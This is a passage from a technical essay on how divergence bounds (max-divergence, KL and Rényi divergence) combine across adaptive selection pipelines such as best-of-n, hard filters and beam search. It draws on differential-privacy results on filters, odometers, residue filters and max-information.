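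Allowances also combine differently in the two layouts. Suppose stage 1 satisfies the inequality with t1 and δ1, and stage 2 satisfies it with t2 and δ2. If each stage adds a new part, and stage 2's guarantee holds after every first part, the complete output satisfies the inequality with t1 + t2 and δ1 + δ2. If stage 2 selects again among stage 1's outputs, substituting one inequality into the other gives

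P2(A) ≤ e^(t1+t2) · P0(A) + e^(t2) · δ1 + δ2.

The second stage can favor exactly the outputs that the first stage's allowance covers, so it can multiply that allowance by up to e^(t2). In the rare-set pipeline, the first stage raised only the set's probability, to 0.01, so it satisfies the inequality with t1 = 0 and δ1 = 0.01. The filter that follows multiplies the allowance by 100, to 1, and every distribution satisfies the resulting bound.

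Statisticians face the same multiplication when they reuse data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) consider an analysis that would mislead with probability β on fresh data, but the analyst chooses it after seeing earlier results from the data it will be run on. If those results fit into k bits, they can take at most 2^k values, and the analysis misleads with probability at most 2^k · β.

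The failure probability allowed at the last stage is not multiplied, so a designer can add the max-divergences of the earlier stages to a bound on the last stage that holds except with probability δ. With best-of-10 as the last stage and δ = 1%, this saves only 0.009 nats. The full saving is available again if the scores are statistically independent in the base distribution. The total for 20 best-of-10 stages on 20 such continuous scores again stays below 36.1 nats for 99% of outputs.

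## Can stage budgets be chosen along the way at no extra cost?

In part-by-part filtering, a pipeline can choose each stage's divergence budget as it goes without loosening the total bound, as long as it measures divergence with a single number such as max-divergence, KL divergence or a Rényi divergence. This is not true in general if the pipeline tracks the whole distribution of the log-ratio to get a tighter total bound.

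In the adaptive pipelines so far, selection rules could depend on earlier outcomes, but the limits on each stage's divergence could not. *Full adaptivity* lets those limits depend on earlier outcomes too. For example, a cook whose starter turns out dull might choose the best of 50 main courses instead of 10, then offset the extra divergence by choosing the best of only 2 desserts. Stopping early also counts as full adaptivity, because a stage that never runs adds no divergence.

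Until 2016, differential privacy had the same restriction, which is awkward for people exploring data because they rarely know beforehand how many questions they will ask. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) then defined two devices for lifting it. A *privacy filter* is a stopping rule that halts the run before a release that would take the total over a preset budget. An *odometer* has no budget and instead reports a running bound on the log-ratio. This bound has to hold at every point of the run at once, so the analyst can stop at any time and rely on the latest figure. In a selection pipeline, a privacy filter would track the budget and determine whether another stage may run, but despite its name it would not select candidates.

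### Budgets in a single number

Suppose the pipeline sets each stage's max-divergence limit after seeing the earlier parts of the output, and the limits add up to at most B on every path. Each output's total log-ratio is the sum of the stage log-ratios along its path, so it is at most B. The pipeline's max-divergence is therefore also at most B.

The product of the cook's three batch sizes must not exceed 1,000. After a good starter the sizes are 10, 10 and 10, and after a dull one they are 10, 50 and 2. Both products are 1,000, so no dinner becomes more than 1,000 times as likely, and the max-divergence is at most 6.908 nats. Adding each stage's largest possible limit would give a looser bound of log(10 · 50 · 10), or 8.517 nats.

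By the chain rule, the total KL divergence is the average of the running total over the pipeline's own paths, so if the running total never exceeds B, neither does the total KL divergence. The cook's KL divergences add up to 4.21 nats after a good starter and 4.53 after a dull one, so 4.53 nats is a safe budget. If half the starters are dull, the actual total is 4.37 nats.

The pipeline has to set a stage's limit before it draws any candidates for that stage. A cook who tries ten main courses, and will try up to 40 more if none is good enough, must budget log 50 from the start, even on evenings when the first ten are enough.

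Rényi budgets are free as well. Let d be a stage's limit at order α, given its history. By the definition of Rényi divergence, the average of

e^((α−1) · (log-ratio − d))

over the stage's outputs is at most 1. Multiply these factors together along a path. The product starts at 1, and no stage can raise its average, whatever limit the pipeline chose for that stage. At the end, the limits on each path add up to at most B, so the average of e^((α−1) · total log-ratio) is at most e^((α−1)B). The pipeline's divergence at order α is therefore at most B. Whitehouse and colleagues use this argument, and credit Feldman and Zrnic with the first Rényi filter.

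This lets a best-of-n pipeline change n partway through. Twenty best-of-10 stages have a total order-2 divergence of 33.2 nats, which led to a bound of 37.8 nats for 99% of outputs. A best-of-4 stage has an order-2 divergence of 0.827 nats, so after ten best-of-10 stages the pipeline could switch to 20 best-of-4 stages and stay within 33.2 nats. The bound of 37.8 nats holds even if the outcomes of the first ten stages determine whether the pipeline switches.

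### Budgets with a small allowance

For many weak stages, advanced composition gives a smaller bound on the total than the plain sum does, and the bound holds except with probability δ. Rogers and colleagues show that the limits used in a fully adaptive pipeline can be put into the formula afterwards for plain sums, but not for advanced composition. The proof of advanced composition uses a number λ chosen to suit S, the sum of the squared limits. If S depends on the outcomes, no single λ suits every path.

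A privacy filter avoids the difficulty because the designer presets S. The first such filter, by Rogers and colleagues, gave a bound with the right growth rate but large constants. For 100 stages with log-ratios between −0.1 and 0.1, and δ = 10^(−6), its bound is about 8.7 nats. Whitehouse and colleagues' filter gives 5.8 nats, exactly what advanced composition gives when the designer fixes everything beforehand. Under the same budget, a pipeline could switch after 50 of these stages to 200 stages with log-ratios between −0.05 and 0.05, because S would still be 1.

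The certificate doesn't improve if the run stops early. The formula gives 4.0 nats for 50 stages planned in advance, but that figure doesn't apply to a run that was planned for 100 stages and stopped at 50 because of results observed along the way.

An odometer's bound has to hold at every stopping time, so it is slightly looser. Rogers and colleagues show why with an adversary who controls only when to stop, and who does so as soon as the accumulated log-ratio is unusually high for the number of rounds so far. This is unlikely at any given round, but a long run gives it many chances to happen. An odometer must therefore replace log(1/δ) with something like log(log(n)/δ), where n is the number of records in the dataset. For a million records and δ = 10^(−6), this raises the square-root term by about 9%.

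Whitehouse and colleagues built several odometers that come close to the best possible. One of them, with its tuning constant at 0.1, gives these bounds in nats for stages with limits of ±0.1:

| Stages run | Plain sum | Advanced composition, planned in advance | Odometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 13.3 |

Like advanced composition itself, the odometer does not cover hard filters or best-of-n stages.

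### Why exact accounting can fail

For 20 best-of-10 stages, the exact distribution of the log-ratio gave a bound of 36.1 nats, tighter than the 37.8 from Rényi divergence. In differential privacy, this distribution is called the *privacy loss distribution*. If each stage has the same distribution after every history, standard software can quickly compute the distribution of the total. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a pipeline can exceed its budget under a rule called the *natural filter*. Before each stage, this rule computes the distribution of the total including that stage, and continues only if it fits the budget.

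We can compare distributions by plotting the smallest valid allowance δ against the threshold t. This δ is the hockey-stick divergence from the previous section. One stage *dominates* another if its curve is at least as high at every threshold. (Statisticians call this the Blackwell order.) If two curves cross, neither stage dominates the other. The budget is also such a curve, and the natural filter checks that the curve for the stages on the current path stays on or below it.

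The failure appears even in a game with two rounds. An adversary runs a first stage, sees its outcome, and then picks one of two second stages, M1 or M2. The first stage followed by either one fits the budget if the choice is fixed in advance. If the first outcome has log-ratio ℓ, the threshold left for the second stage is t − ℓ, so the allowance for the whole game is the average, over first outcomes, of the chosen second stage's allowance at t − ℓ. If the allowance curves of M1 and M2 cross, the adversary can pick whichever is higher at t − ℓ after each outcome. The average can then exceed what either fixed choice gives, and the total can exceed the budget.

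Single numbers don't have this problem, because a + max(b, c) equals max(a + b, a + c). For curves, combining the first stage with the upper envelope of M1 and M2 can give a larger result than taking the upper envelope of the two combinations.

Regehr and colleagues extend this to any number of rounds with a *Bellman equation*, which works out the value of a sequence of decisions from the last one backwards. The worst-case cost of a rule is the upper envelope, over all first stages that the rule allows, of

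(first stage) combined with (worst-case cost of the rule that then remains).

The result is a curve, and the adversary may need a different strategy to reach it at each threshold.

From this they derive a condition for safety. If the allowed stages and all their combinations are *totally ordered*, meaning that one of any two combinations dominates the other, the natural filter enforces every budget. If neither of two combinations dominates the other, the filter fails to enforce at least one budget. This converse excludes *degenerate* stages, whose log-ratio has only one possible finite value.

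Few kinds of private release meet the condition. Adding normally distributed noise does, because two such releases together are equivalent to a single release with less noise. Releases with a plain limit of ±ε don't, because although any two single releases can be ranked by privacy, it may not be possible to rank two weak ones together against one stronger one. The natural filter is therefore safe for two ±ε releases but not for three or more.

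Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, independently found the same failure. Their counterexample uses the standard building block of private machine learning, which adds normal noise to a statistic computed on a random part of the data. Regehr and colleagues report a gap in Tran and colleagues' original proof of the converse, which assumed only that some release has unbounded log-ratios. Tran and colleagues have since revised their theorem to assume that an allowed release has a smooth error curve whose slope changes over some interval. Regehr and colleagues' version doesn't need this assumption, so it also covers releases with finitely many outcomes.

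Tran and colleagues also prove that the total log-ratio is approximately normal under full adaptivity if its accumulated mean and variance end up nearly the same on every path and its variance is similar under both distributions. Best-of-10 is far from meeting the second condition, since its log-ratio has a variance of 0.81 over winners and 81 over base candidates.

### Hard filters pass the test, best-of-n stages do not

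Like the earlier privacy theorems, these results apply to a filtered distribution and its base. Neither paper was written for selection stages, but the conditions for applying the results to them are easy to check.

A hard filter dominates any other with a higher pass rate, and several in a row are equivalent to a single one. Hard filters are therefore totally ordered, and a pipeline can choose their pass rates along the way under any budget. They are also the degenerate case that the converse excludes, because all their outputs have the same log-ratio. Regehr and colleagues give an example of a degenerate release that always produces 0 on one dataset, and produces 0 or 1 with equal probability on the other. This is a hard filter that passes half of its candidates. They call the exclusion harmless because nobody uses such mechanisms for privacy, but hard filters are common in selection pipelines.

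If only hard filters have run so far, every outcome leaves the same threshold for the remaining stages, so an adversary gains nothing by seeing the outcome before choosing the next stage's budget.

Single best-of-n stages with continuous scores are also totally ordered. Selection gives the top fraction s of the base distribution probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, which rises with n for every s, so a larger n always dominates. A two-stage pipeline can therefore choose its second n after seeing the first part, even under exact accounting.

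Combinations of best-of-n stages are not totally ordered. Two best-of-2 stages on separate parts have a larger max-divergence than one best-of-3 stage (1.386 nats against 1.099) but a smaller KL divergence (0.386 against 0.432). Neither option dominates the other, because a dominating option would be at least as large in both divergences. By Regehr and colleagues' theorem, exact accounting therefore fails for some budget.

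We can write down such a budget. In one example, the first stage is a best-of-2, and the pipeline then runs either one best-of-3 stage or two more best-of-2 stages, always on new parts. The budget is the upper envelope of the curves for these two fixed plans, so both plans fit within it. The curves cross at a threshold of log 2.615, or 0.961 nats, where each plan needs an allowance of 0.117.

The plan can also depend on the first stage's outcome. Best-of-3 requires the larger allowance when the remaining threshold is below 0.566 nats, and above that, the two best-of-2 stages do. When the total threshold is at the crossing point, 0.961 nats, the worst choice is to run best-of-3 if the first winner's rank is above 0.743 and the two best-of-2 stages otherwise. This raises the required allowance from 0.117 to 0.121. Outputs with a log-ratio above 0.961 nats have a base probability of 11.2%. With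 an allowance of 0.117, the budget caps their final probability at 41.1%, but the pipeline produces them 41.5% of the time.

That is a small breach, and Regehr and colleagues prove that breaches stay moderate in the important case where the budget is a single threshold ε with allowance δ. If the natural filter admits up to k stages, the pipeline still satisfies a bound in which ε + 1 and δ are each multiplied by a factor that grows only like log k. Their proof sorts log-ratios by size into about log k levels, each covering a factor of two, and keeps a separate additive budget for each level. Whether the log k factor is necessary remains open.

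The proof assumes that each stage is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two distributions leaves the distribution of the log-ratio unchanged. Best-of-n is not symmetric, because its log-ratio has an upper limit but no lower one. The log k result therefore does not cover best-of-n pipelines, but the bounds from max-divergence and Rényi budgets still hold.

### Spending from a remaining budget

Regehr and colleagues' remedy is to keep track of what remains of the budget instead of what the pipeline has spent. After each stage, a *residue filter* replaces the budget with a smaller one, chosen so that

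(new budget) combined with (the stage just run)

never exceeds the old budget at any threshold. The next stage has to fit the new budget. Safety follows by induction. If the new budget covers whatever comes later, the old budget covers that together with the current stage, however the pipeline makes its later choices.

The max-divergence filter is a residue filter that subtracts each stage's limit from B, and the Rényi filter works the same way. When the natural filter is safe for every budget, it is equivalent to a residue filter that always keeps the largest possible remainder. Otherwise, the upper envelope of all valid remainders is too large to be a valid remainder.

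A good choice of remainder can recover most of the benefit expected from exact accounting. When the budget is a normal distribution shifted by μ, the older filter covers each release with a normal curve and subtracts that curve's squared shift from μ². For a release with limits of ±0.1, it subtracts 0.0157. Regehr and colleagues instead search for the largest normal remainder that still fits, which subtracts only about 0.0100 when the remaining budget is large. On average, the new filter permits about 57% more small releases, asymptotically as many as if the analyst had fixed them all in advance. However, no normal curve covers a best-of-n stage, because best-of-n suppresses the lowest-ranked candidates more strongly than any shift does.

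For best-of-n, the same principle works with slots. Suppose the budget is 20 best-of-10 stages, which keep 99% of outputs below 36.1 nats. Each stage uses one slot and may be a best-of-n with any n up to 10. Because best-of-10 dominates every smaller n, the stage just run and the remaining slots together never exceed the slots available before it. The pipeline can therefore reduce n or stop early based on anything observed so far, and the inequality with t = 36.1 and δ = 1% still holds. This also applies to language models, because their stages never exceed the continuous version, by the data processing inequality.

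Merging two slots into one best-of-100 stage is not allowed, because that stage has a KL divergence of 3.615 nats, more than the 2.805 nats of two best-of-10 stages. If a pipeline has to allow such exchanges, its budget can be set in order-2 Rényi divergence instead, which is 3.92 nats for best-of-100 and 1.66 nats for best-of-10, but the bound is then looser, at 37.8 nats.

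## Can an optimizer that designs the pipeline as it goes beat the sum?

An optimizer that designs a pipeline as it goes cannot push the pipeline's max-divergence above a correctly stated sum. It may write a new scorer after seeing which candidates survived, return to rejected candidates, keep drawing until something good turns up, or run several pipelines and keep the best result. These choices affect which outcomes become more likely, but how much more likely an outcome can become depends on the number of draws the optimizer examined, which we can count without knowing its rules. An adaptive pipeline can, however, reach the same divergence with much less work than a fixed one.

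### One output from a pool of draws

Suppose an optimizer receives N independent draws from P0 and outputs one of them. The output can lie in a set A only if at least one draw does, so

P(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − P0(A))^N.

The right-hand side is at most N · P0(A), which gives the max-divergence bound of log N. The full expression is tighter when A is not rare. With 100 draws, a set with a base probability of 1% can reach at most 63.4%, whereas the log N bound alone would allow 100%. The inequality holds however the optimizer chooses. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, define a selection rule just as broadly, as any method of choosing one draw that may depend on all of them.

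The same inequality limits KL divergence. Sort the outcomes from the largest ratio P/P0 to the smallest, and let r(s) be the ratio at position s, where s is the share of base probability that comes earlier in the order. The top fraction s of the base distribution then has a probability after selection equal to the integral of r from 0 to s, and the pool inequality caps this at 1 − (1 − s)^N. Best-of-N with continuous scores reaches the cap at every s, because its ratio at position s is b(s) = N(1 − s)^(N−1). Mathematicians say that b *majorizes* r, meaning that b is at least as concentrated at the top, however much of the top we look at. The difference between the two KL divergences is

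KL(best-of-N) − KL(P‖P0) = ∫ b · log(b/r) ds + ∫ (b − r) · log r ds.

The integral of b · log(b/r) is itself a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. The other integral cannot be negative either, because log r falls as s rises, and b has more of its total at small s than r does. (If r is zero somewhere, we can mix in a little of the base distribution and let the amount shrink to nothing.) Every rule for choosing one of N draws therefore satisfies

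KL(P‖P0) ≤ log N − (N−1)/N.

Point masses don't affect the result, because we can attach a random number to each candidate to break ties in the sorting and let the selection ignore that number.

The same ordering holds for any other convex function of the ratio in place of t · log t, so best-of-N also has the largest Rényi divergence at every order above 1 and the largest hockey-stick divergence at every threshold. A certificate for best-of-N therefore covers every other rule that uses N draws. For example, after 20 best-of-10 stages, a bound of 36.1 nats holds for 99% of outputs, and it still holds whatever rule each stage uses to pick from its ten draws.

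If a best-of-m stage chooses among winners of a best-of-n stage, its output is one of nm base draws, so the KL divergence is at most log(nm) − 1 + 1/(nm). This pool bound holds even if the optimizer designs the second score after reading all nm candidates. For best-of-10 applied twice, the bound is 3.615 nats, which is the true total when both stages use the same score. The mixed rule (KL divergence for the last stage, max-divergence for the rest) gives 3.705 nats. For ten rounds of best-of-2, the pool bound is 5.93 nats and the mixed rule gives 6.43.

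Counting draws instead of comparisons also avoids an inflated bound. Suppose a judge chooses among 64 answers by comparing two at a time, often returning to earlier losers, and needs 200 comparisons. Adding log 2 for each comparison would give a bound of 138.6 nats. But the winner is one of 64 draws, so its max-divergence is at most 4.16 nats and its KL divergence at most 3.17.

### When the number of draws depends on what turns up

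Optimizers rarely fix N in advance. They stop early when a candidate looks good and continue when none does. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, analyse such procedures for data compression. A sender and a receiver share the same endless list of random draws, and the sender transmits only the position of a suitable one. The sender examines the draws X1, X2, … in order and decides after each whether to continue. Let K be the number of draws examined. Goc and Flamich prove that turning P0 into P this way takes an average of at least e^D∞ draws, where D∞ is the max-divergence (they state it in bits). Read in the other direction, the theorem is a bound on the pipeline:

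D∞(P‖P0) ≤ log E[K].

The proof takes one line if the output is the last draw examined:

P(A) = Σ Pr(K = k, X_k in A) ≤ Σ Pr(K ≥ k, X_k in A) = Σ Pr(K ≥ k) · P0(A) = E[K] · P0(A).

The inequality holds because K = k is a special case of K ≥ k. The next step holds because the sender decides whether to examine draw k before seeing it, so that decision is independent of X_k. Finally, the probabilities Pr(K ≥ k) add up to the mean of K.

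In *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, Flamich (2024) credits this case to Letac (1975) and gives a proof that also lets the optimizer stop and then output any earlier draw. Let J be the position of the chosen draw. The proof now starts from Pr(J = k, X_k in A), which is still at most Pr(K ≥ k, X_k in A), because the optimizer cannot output a draw it never examined. The rest is unchanged. Intuitively, the optimizer examines an average of E[K] · P0(A) draws in A, and it needs at least one to produce an output in A. Goc and Flamich also cover an optimizer that picks the next draw from an unordered collection, provided each unexamined draw still follows P0 given everything the optimizer has seen.

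K has to include every draw the optimizer examines. In a best-of-1,000 stage, the winner's position is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, so it averages 500.5. Using that average for K would give log 500.5, or 6.22 nats, which is less than the true max-divergence of 6.91.

For hard filters and best-of-n stages with fixed rules, log E[K] equals the sum of the stages' max-divergence bounds. The bound log E[K] still holds when the optimizer picks the stages as it goes.

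Stopping early can raise the KL divergence by almost one nat without changing the average number of draws. If a set has a base probability of 1%, a pool of 100 draws contains a member of it 63.4% of the time. No rule for choosing from the pool has a KL divergence above 3.615 nats. An optimizer that stops at the first member of the set also uses 100 draws on average, but it always succeeds and has a KL divergence of 4.605 nats. The max-divergence bound is log 100 in both cases, and stopping early does not beat it.

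If a stage's average number of draws is known, its budget can also be smaller than the most draws it might make would require. The cook who tries ten main courses, and 40 more if none is good enough, had to budget log 50, or 3.91 nats. If she tries the extra 40 on at most one evening in five, whatever the starter was, she tries at most 18 main courses on average, and a budget of log 18, or 2.89 nats, is enough.

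### A rare trigger

The bound uses the logarithm of the average number of draws, which can be far larger than the average of the logarithm. Suppose an optimizer outputs its first draw unless that draw falls in a particular set that has 1% probability, in which case it makes 10,000 more draws and outputs the best of those. The average number of draws is 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 101, so the max-divergence is at most log 101, or about 4.6 nats.

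Averaging the logarithm of each run's number of draws can greatly understate how much likelier an outcome becomes. Most runs contribute zero and one in a hundred contributes 9.21 nats, so the average is about 0.09, which would imply that no outcome had become more than 10% likelier. But a top-scoring outcome outside the 1% set becomes 101 times as likely, because it can be the first draw, with its base probability, or win after a trigger, with 100 times its base probability.

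The average of log K can also be too small to bound the KL divergence. A hard filter that passes half of all candidates has a KL divergence of 0.693 nats, but the average of log K is only 0.508. The entropy of the winner's position J is a valid upper bound. Given J = k, no set can have more than 1/Pr(J = k) times its base probability, so the KL divergence given J = k is at most log(1/Pr(J = k)). The average of this bound over k is the entropy of J, and by convexity the KL divergence of the whole mixture is at most that average. Goc and Flamich prove a sharper version for procedures that output the last draw examined, using a new divergence that lies between the KL divergence and the entropy.

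In the rare-trigger example, the entropy is 0.15 nats, but the actual KL divergence is about 0.04 if scores are unrelated to membership in the 1% set.

### Choosing among finished pipelines

An optimizer can also run M complete pipelines, look at all the results and keep one. Let P_i be the output distribution of pipeline i and c_i its max-divergence. The chosen output lies in A only if at least one pipeline produced an output in A, so

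P(A) ≤ P_1(A) + … + P_M(A) ≤ (e^c_1 + … + e^c_M) · P0(A).

If none of the M pipelines has a max-divergence above c, the total is at most c + log M. Choosing among 20 pipelines with a max-divergence of log 10 each gives a bound of log 200, or 5.30 nats. When the pipelines are unequal, the most selective one largely determines the bound. Nineteen pipelines with a factor of 10 and one with a factor of 1,000 give a combined factor of 1,190, so the bound is only 0.17 nats higher than for the most selective pipeline alone.

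The pipelines can share draws, and the optimizer can design each one after seeing what the earlier ones produced, as long as each c_i holds no matter what they produced. If all the pipelines select from one pool of N draws, the bound of log N also applies, and it may be smaller.

Adding log M to the bound works for max-divergence but not for KL divergence. In the rare-set example, one stage raised a set's probability from e^(−100) to 1% with a KL divergence of 0.94 nats. If an optimizer runs that stage 100 times and keeps an output from the set whenever one appears, it gets one 63.4% of the time. The KL divergence is then 62.7 nats, far more than the 5.55 nats given by 0.94 + log 100. Choosing among pipelines also increases the allowance for failure. If each pipeline's guarantee can fail with probability δ, the bound after choosing among M of them has an allowance of M · δ.

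Searching for a design can add to the divergence bound if the chosen design is applied to the same data that guided the choice. If an optimizer tries 20 designs, picks the most promising one, discards the trial outputs and runs that design on fresh draws, the search adds nothing to the bound. The design is fixed once the trials are over, so its own max-divergence bound applies to the new output whatever the trials showed. But a designer who inspects a stream of candidates, uses it to pick one of eight filters and applies that filter to the same stream adds up to log 8, even though she runs only one filter. The other seven count because she would have chosen them if the stream had looked different.

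### Reusing one dataset

Data analysts who reuse a dataset are often in this designer's position. The factor of 2^k that Dwork and colleagues proved for k bits of earlier results comes from adding up probabilities, just as for M pipelines. Each of the 2^k possible earlier results leads to one next analysis, and each of those analyses is misleading on a small share of datasets. The analyst is misled only if the actual dataset falls in one of those shares, so the probability of being misled is at most their sum.

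Short answers therefore make reuse safer, and answers that are nearly always the same can be described briefly. Dwork and colleagues use this in an algorithm called SparseValidate, which checks an analyst's findings against reserved data and reports only yes or no. Suppose an analyst asks for 1,000 checks, and at most five report a problem. There are about 8.3 trillion possible sequences of answers, so the bound grows by log(8.3 × 10^12), or 29.7 nats. With no limit on the number of problems, it would grow by 1,000 · log 2, or 693 nats.

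Dwork and colleagues also introduced *max-information*, which combines this counting argument with differential privacy. It is the largest value of

log( Pr(dataset x, given result y) / Pr(dataset x) )

over all datasets and results. This is a max-divergence. It compares the actual pairs of dataset and result with pairs in which the result came from a different, independent dataset. With a max-information of k nats, any coincidence between the data and the choice of analysis is at most e^k times as likely as it would be on fresh data. Mutual information, the KL version of the same comparison, gives no such protection. One bit of mutual information can raise an event from about one in a million to 2.5%, whereas one bit of max-information can only double it.

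Max-information has an adaptive composition theorem. If one analysis has max-information k1 except for an allowance β1, and a later one has k2 and β2 whatever the earlier result was, then together they have at most k1 + k2, with allowance β1 + β2. The theorem extends to any number of analyses. The allowances add, as they did in part-by-part filtering, because each analysis produces a new result and leaves the dataset unchanged. The theorem requires each bound to hold for every possible distribution of datasets, and this condition is essential.

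The allowance is necessary because a short result can have a large max-information. Suppose a test returns yes for exactly one of a million equally likely datasets. After a yes, that dataset is a million times as likely as before, so the max-information of this one-bit answer is 13.8 nats. Dwork and colleagues ignore such rare results and prove a bound of log(M/β) for an analysis with M possible results and an allowance β.

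Going through max-information gives a weaker bound. With 20 possible results, each leading to an analysis that misleads with probability 0.0001, adding the probabilities bounds the overall chance of being misled at 0.002. The max-information bound is 0.089.

Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, avoid the loss with a different measure. *Maximal leakage* is

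log Σ_y max_x Pr(result y, given dataset x).

Maximal leakage never exceeds log M, needs no allowance, and also adds up under adaptive composition. For the one-in-a-million test it is log 2, because each of the two answers is certain for some dataset. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) relates it to max-divergence. Max-information compares the actual pairs of datasets and results with independent pairs in which the results keep their actual frequencies. Maximal leakage is the smallest max-divergence we can get by choosing those frequencies ourselves. If yes and no each have frequency one half, each answer is at most twice as likely on any dataset as in the comparison, which gives log 2.

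Maximal leakage also tightens the log M bound for pipelines when the choice is partly random. Suppose an optimizer has 20 finished outputs and picks the best one half the time and a random one otherwise. Each output's chance of being picked is at most 0.525. These maximum chances sum to 10.5 over the 20 outputs, so the choice adds at most log 10.5 = 2.35 nats, instead of log 20 = 3.00 nats.

### Why the order of analyses can matter

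Differential privacy with δ = 0 limits max-information for every distribution of datasets. Dwork and colleagues show that an analysis with parameter ε on n records has a max-information of at most εn. If the records are independent of each other, a much smaller bound holds with an allowance β:

ε²n/2 + ε · √( n · log(2/β)/2 ).

For 10,000 records, ε = 0.01 and β = 10^(−6), the general bound is 100 nats and the bound for independent records is 3.19 nats. The second bound is smaller for the same reason as in advanced composition, but here the log-ratio is a sum over records instead of stages.

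Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) show how to use such a bound in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*. To keep the chance of a false discovery below α, an analyst with max-information of k nats and an allowance β should test at the level (α − β)/e^k. At 3.19 nats, keeping that chance below 5% means testing at about 0.2%.

They also prove a bound for differential privacy with δ above zero, but only for datasets with independent records. No useful bound holds for all datasets, and their counterexample shows how badly a sum can fail without such a bound. It uses a string of n random bits as the dataset and divides all possible strings into error-correcting codes, which are groups in which any two strings differ in many places.

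The first analysis reports which group contains the dataset. This takes few bits because there are far fewer groups than strings. The second analysis receives a group label and finds the string in that group closest to the dataset. It adds random noise to the distance, outputs the string if the noisy distance is small, and otherwise outputs nothing. For any label fixed in advance, a random dataset is almost never close to a string in the group, so the second analysis nearly always outputs nothing and has a max-information of at most one bit, with an allowance of 2δ. But if the label comes from the first analysis, the dataset is in the group, and the second analysis outputs the entire dataset with probability at least 1 − δ.

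For a million bits, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^(−6), the group label takes about 19,000 bits. The sum of the separate bounds would be only slightly larger, but the true max-information is at least 999,999 bits.

The error is the same as measuring a filter's pass rate on base candidates instead of survivors. The one-bit bound holds when the second analysis runs on fresh, independent bits, but the first result has already narrowed the possible datasets to one group. Rogers and colleagues point out that the reverse order is safe: an analysis whose bound needs independent records can go first, and analyses whose bounds hold for every distribution can follow in any order.

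### Divergence bought per draw

When complete outputs are chosen from a pool, the number of draws limits divergence, but divergence is not a measure of effort in general. The amount each extra draw adds to the KL bound quickly shrinks, from 0.19 nats for the second draw to 0.01 for the hundredth.

This link does not hold for part-by-part filtering. Choosing the best of 4 candidates for each of ten blocks requires generating 40 blocks, as much text as four complete outputs. By the blockwise theorem, the resulting KL divergence can reach 6.36 nats. Reaching that by choosing among complete outputs would require 1,575 of them.

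| Method | Text generated, in complete outputs | KL bound | Max-divergence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 complete outputs | 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| Best-of-4 on each of ten blocks | 4 | 6.36 | 13.86 |
| Each of ten blocks redrawn until it is in the top quarter | 4 on average | 13.86 | 13.86 |
| Best of 1,575 complete outputs | 1,575 | 6.36 | 7.36 |
| Best of 1,048,576 complete outputs | 1,048,576 | 12.86 | 13.86 |

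In the blockwise rows, the pipeline assembles the finished text from pieces, choosing among four candidates at each of ten steps, so it can make an outcome up to 4^10 times as likely. The pool bound does not apply here because it assumes the finished text is one of four independent complete draws. Although the pipeline generates only four outputs' worth of text, using four as the limit would understate the maximum increase in likelihood by a factor of 262,144.

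In general, reaching a max-divergence of D takes at least e^D complete draws on average. Splitting the output into T equal parts reduces the text needed to the equivalent of about e^(D/T) complete outputs. Flamich says his lower bound on draws scales very poorly. To address this, his later algorithms use the structure of particular distributions, which makes their average running time exponentially shorter.

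An optimizer cannot exceed the blockwise bound by shifting draws between blocks. Suppose it may draw 40 blocks in total and chooses the number n_t before each of ten steps. Choosing budgets adaptively adds no extra term to the max-divergence bound, so the total is at most the largest possible sum of log n_t. That sum is largest when every n_t is 4, which gives 13.86 nats again. The KL bound likewise remains 6.36 nats.

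*Beam search* keeps several partial outputs and chooses among them later, so it can use later blocks to judge earlier ones. We can still bound its max-divergence by counting copies. Suppose it draws 20 first blocks and keeps any five, then repeatedly draws four continuations of each and keeps any five of the resulting 20, until the texts have ten blocks. Each block multiplies the expected number of copies of a given beginning by at most 4 times that block's base probability. The search therefore makes no text more than 5 · 4^10 times as likely, so the max-divergence is at most log 5 + 10 · log 4, or 15.5 nats. The log 5 is the usual bound for choosing among five finished texts.

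If the search may instead give all 20 draws to whichever beginning looks best, the growth factor is 20 at every step and the bound rises to 10 · log 20, or 30.0 nats. Concentrating the draws thus nearly doubles the bound, even though both searches generate 200 blocks. The sum therefore has to use the largest number of continuations that any one beginning can receive.

A distribution can have a small KL divergence from the base and still be hard to reach. Best-of-7 has a KL divergence above one nat, but Block and Polyanskiy show that some distributions within one nat of the base are out of reach even for far larger pools. In a version of their example, an event has a base probability of 4.5 in a million and the target distribution gives it 10%, at a KL divergence of 0.9 nats. With 11,000 draws, no selection rule can raise the event's probability above 5%. They prove that coming within ε of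 a target's probabilities can take a number of draws that grows exponentially with the KL divergence divided by ε, and that ordinary rejection sampling needs little more than this.

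## What changes when candidates are altered between stages or thresholds are set from the survivors?

A random alteration between stages adds nothing to the divergence bound if it leaves the base distribution unchanged. Any other alteration adds at most the max-divergence it would cause if applied directly to base candidates. Setting each threshold from the current survivors adds no divergence either, as long as the pipeline can draw exact replacements for the candidates it discards. But the designer can then only estimate the total divergence, with some statistical error.

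Some pipelines, unlike those discussed so far, alter the survivors between stages. An evolutionary algorithm mutates its survivors before choosing among them again, and a writing tool may have one model revise drafts that another has approved.

### What an alteration can add

Suppose selection has turned P0 into P, and the pipeline then puts every candidate through the same random procedure. Let P′ be the distribution of the altered candidates, and P0′ the distribution that the procedure would produce from base candidates. By the data processing inequality,

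D(P′‖P0′) ≤ D(P‖P0)

at every Rényi order. If the procedure leaves the base distribution unchanged, P0′ is P0, so altering the candidates cannot move them further from the base. If it does change the base distribution, the triangle inequality adds one term:

D∞(P′‖P0) ≤ D∞(P‖P0) + D∞(P0′‖P0).

By the mixed rule for repeated filtering, this also holds when the first two divergences are KL divergences, but the last must remain a max-divergence.

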